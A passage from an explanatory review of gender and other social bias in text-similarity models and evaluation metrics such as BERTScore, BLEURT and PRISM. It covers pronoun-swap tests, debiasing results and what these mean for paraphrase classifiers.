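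Yadav therefore relies partly on StereoSet, adapted to compare sentences by cosine similarity. For stereotypes about professions, the stereotypical sentence scored 0.0018 higher in the original model and 0.0129 higher after distillation. For gender, the difference rose from −0.0017 to 0.0132, but for race it fell from 0.0094 to −0.0004. The significance tests compare each difference with zero, not with the original model's value, so they do not establish that distillation caused the changes.

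Yadav suggests that distillation copies gender information from the teacher. But copying cannot explain why the distilled base model would be more biased than the original E5 base model, because the original was its teacher. It is plausible but unproven that distillation increases bias.

### Similarity scores that grade generated text

Developers also use similarity to grade translation and summarization software, comparing each output with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, an older measure, counts matching words and phrases. BERTScore instead matches the contextual vectors of the words, so a paraphrase can also score well.

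*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested ten such measures for social bias. For gender, it used 396 pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. For the reference "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help", replacing the second "the nurse" with "she" gave a BERTScore of 72.5, while "he" gave 53.4 (rescaled from 0 to 100). Both sentences should get the same score, because the reference does not give the nurse's gender.

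The table shows the average difference between the two scores, first ignoring its direction and then counting it as positive when the stereotypical sentence scores higher.

| Measure | How it compares texts | Average difference, either direction | Average difference towards the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | matching words and phrases | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | matching contextual vectors | 6.99 | 4.43 |
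| MoverScore | matching contextual vectors | 13.24 | 1.67 |
| BLEURT | BERT fine-tuned on human ratings | 27.08 | 7.92 |
| PRISM | a model trained to paraphrase | 7.13 | 1.31 |
| BARTScore | probability of one text given the other | 9.47 | 3.54 |

Changing the pronoun affected scores from all five newer measures far more than it affected BLEU scores, but much of the change did not follow stereotypes. Scores from PRISM, the measure most closely related to paraphrasing, changed by 7.13 points on average but favoured the stereotype by only 1.31. PRISM often gave a higher score to the pronoun that went against the stereotype, which is still unfair to the person described but is a different problem from consistent stereotyping.

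The experiment also tests whether bias passes from a pretrained model. BERTScore and MoverScore use a pretrained model's vectors without any labelled examples, so there is no task data to reintroduce bias after the model is changed. When the researchers replaced BERT large with the counterfactual model of Webster and colleagues, the average gender difference fell from 4.39 to 2.09 in BERTScore and from 6.68 to 1.86 in MoverScore. The dropout version reduced it to 2.98 and 3.43, respectively. BERTScore's agreement with human ratings of translations hardly changed.

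Fine-tuning can increase the gender difference in scores. The average difference was 8.73 for BERTScore based on BERT base, compared with 29.97 for BLEURT, which fine-tunes the same model on human ratings. This comparison is only approximate because the researchers rescaled each measure by its own highest and lowest scores. They then added small trainable layers to BLEURT and trained it to give the same score when the gender in a sentence changed. This cut the difference to 10.46 and improved BLEURT's agreement with human ratings.

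### From scores to paraphrase decisions

A biased score changes a yes-or-no decision only if it moves a pair across the threshold. With a threshold of 60, BERTScore would accept "she" as a match for "the nurse" and reject "he". A classifier trained on the Microsoft corpus should accept both, given that corpus's rule on pronouns. These pronoun pairs are the closest the research comes to directly testing for gender stereotypes in paraphrase decisions.

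The occupation test is further from a real decision because its sentence pairs are not paraphrases. Webster and colleagues also report only correlations, so their results do not show how often the gap would be large enough to cause a false match.

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on Quora's data, PAWS or the Microsoft corpus and then counted how many of its decisions changed when a person's gender changed. Pretraining could influence a model fine-tuned on Quora's data less than it influences the similarity models, since Quora provides far more labelled pairs, but Quora's labels might also introduce their own stereotypes.

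Most of the evidence concerns women and men in short sentences. *MAFIA* (2024) extended the occupation test to seven gender identities and built similar tests with ten terms for race and eleven for religion. Researchers could adapt these tests for paraphrase classifiers, but the tests would cover only the people a sentence mentions. The main evidence on how models treat people's own writing is the small drop in similarity accuracy on African American English, and it comes from rewritten sentences.
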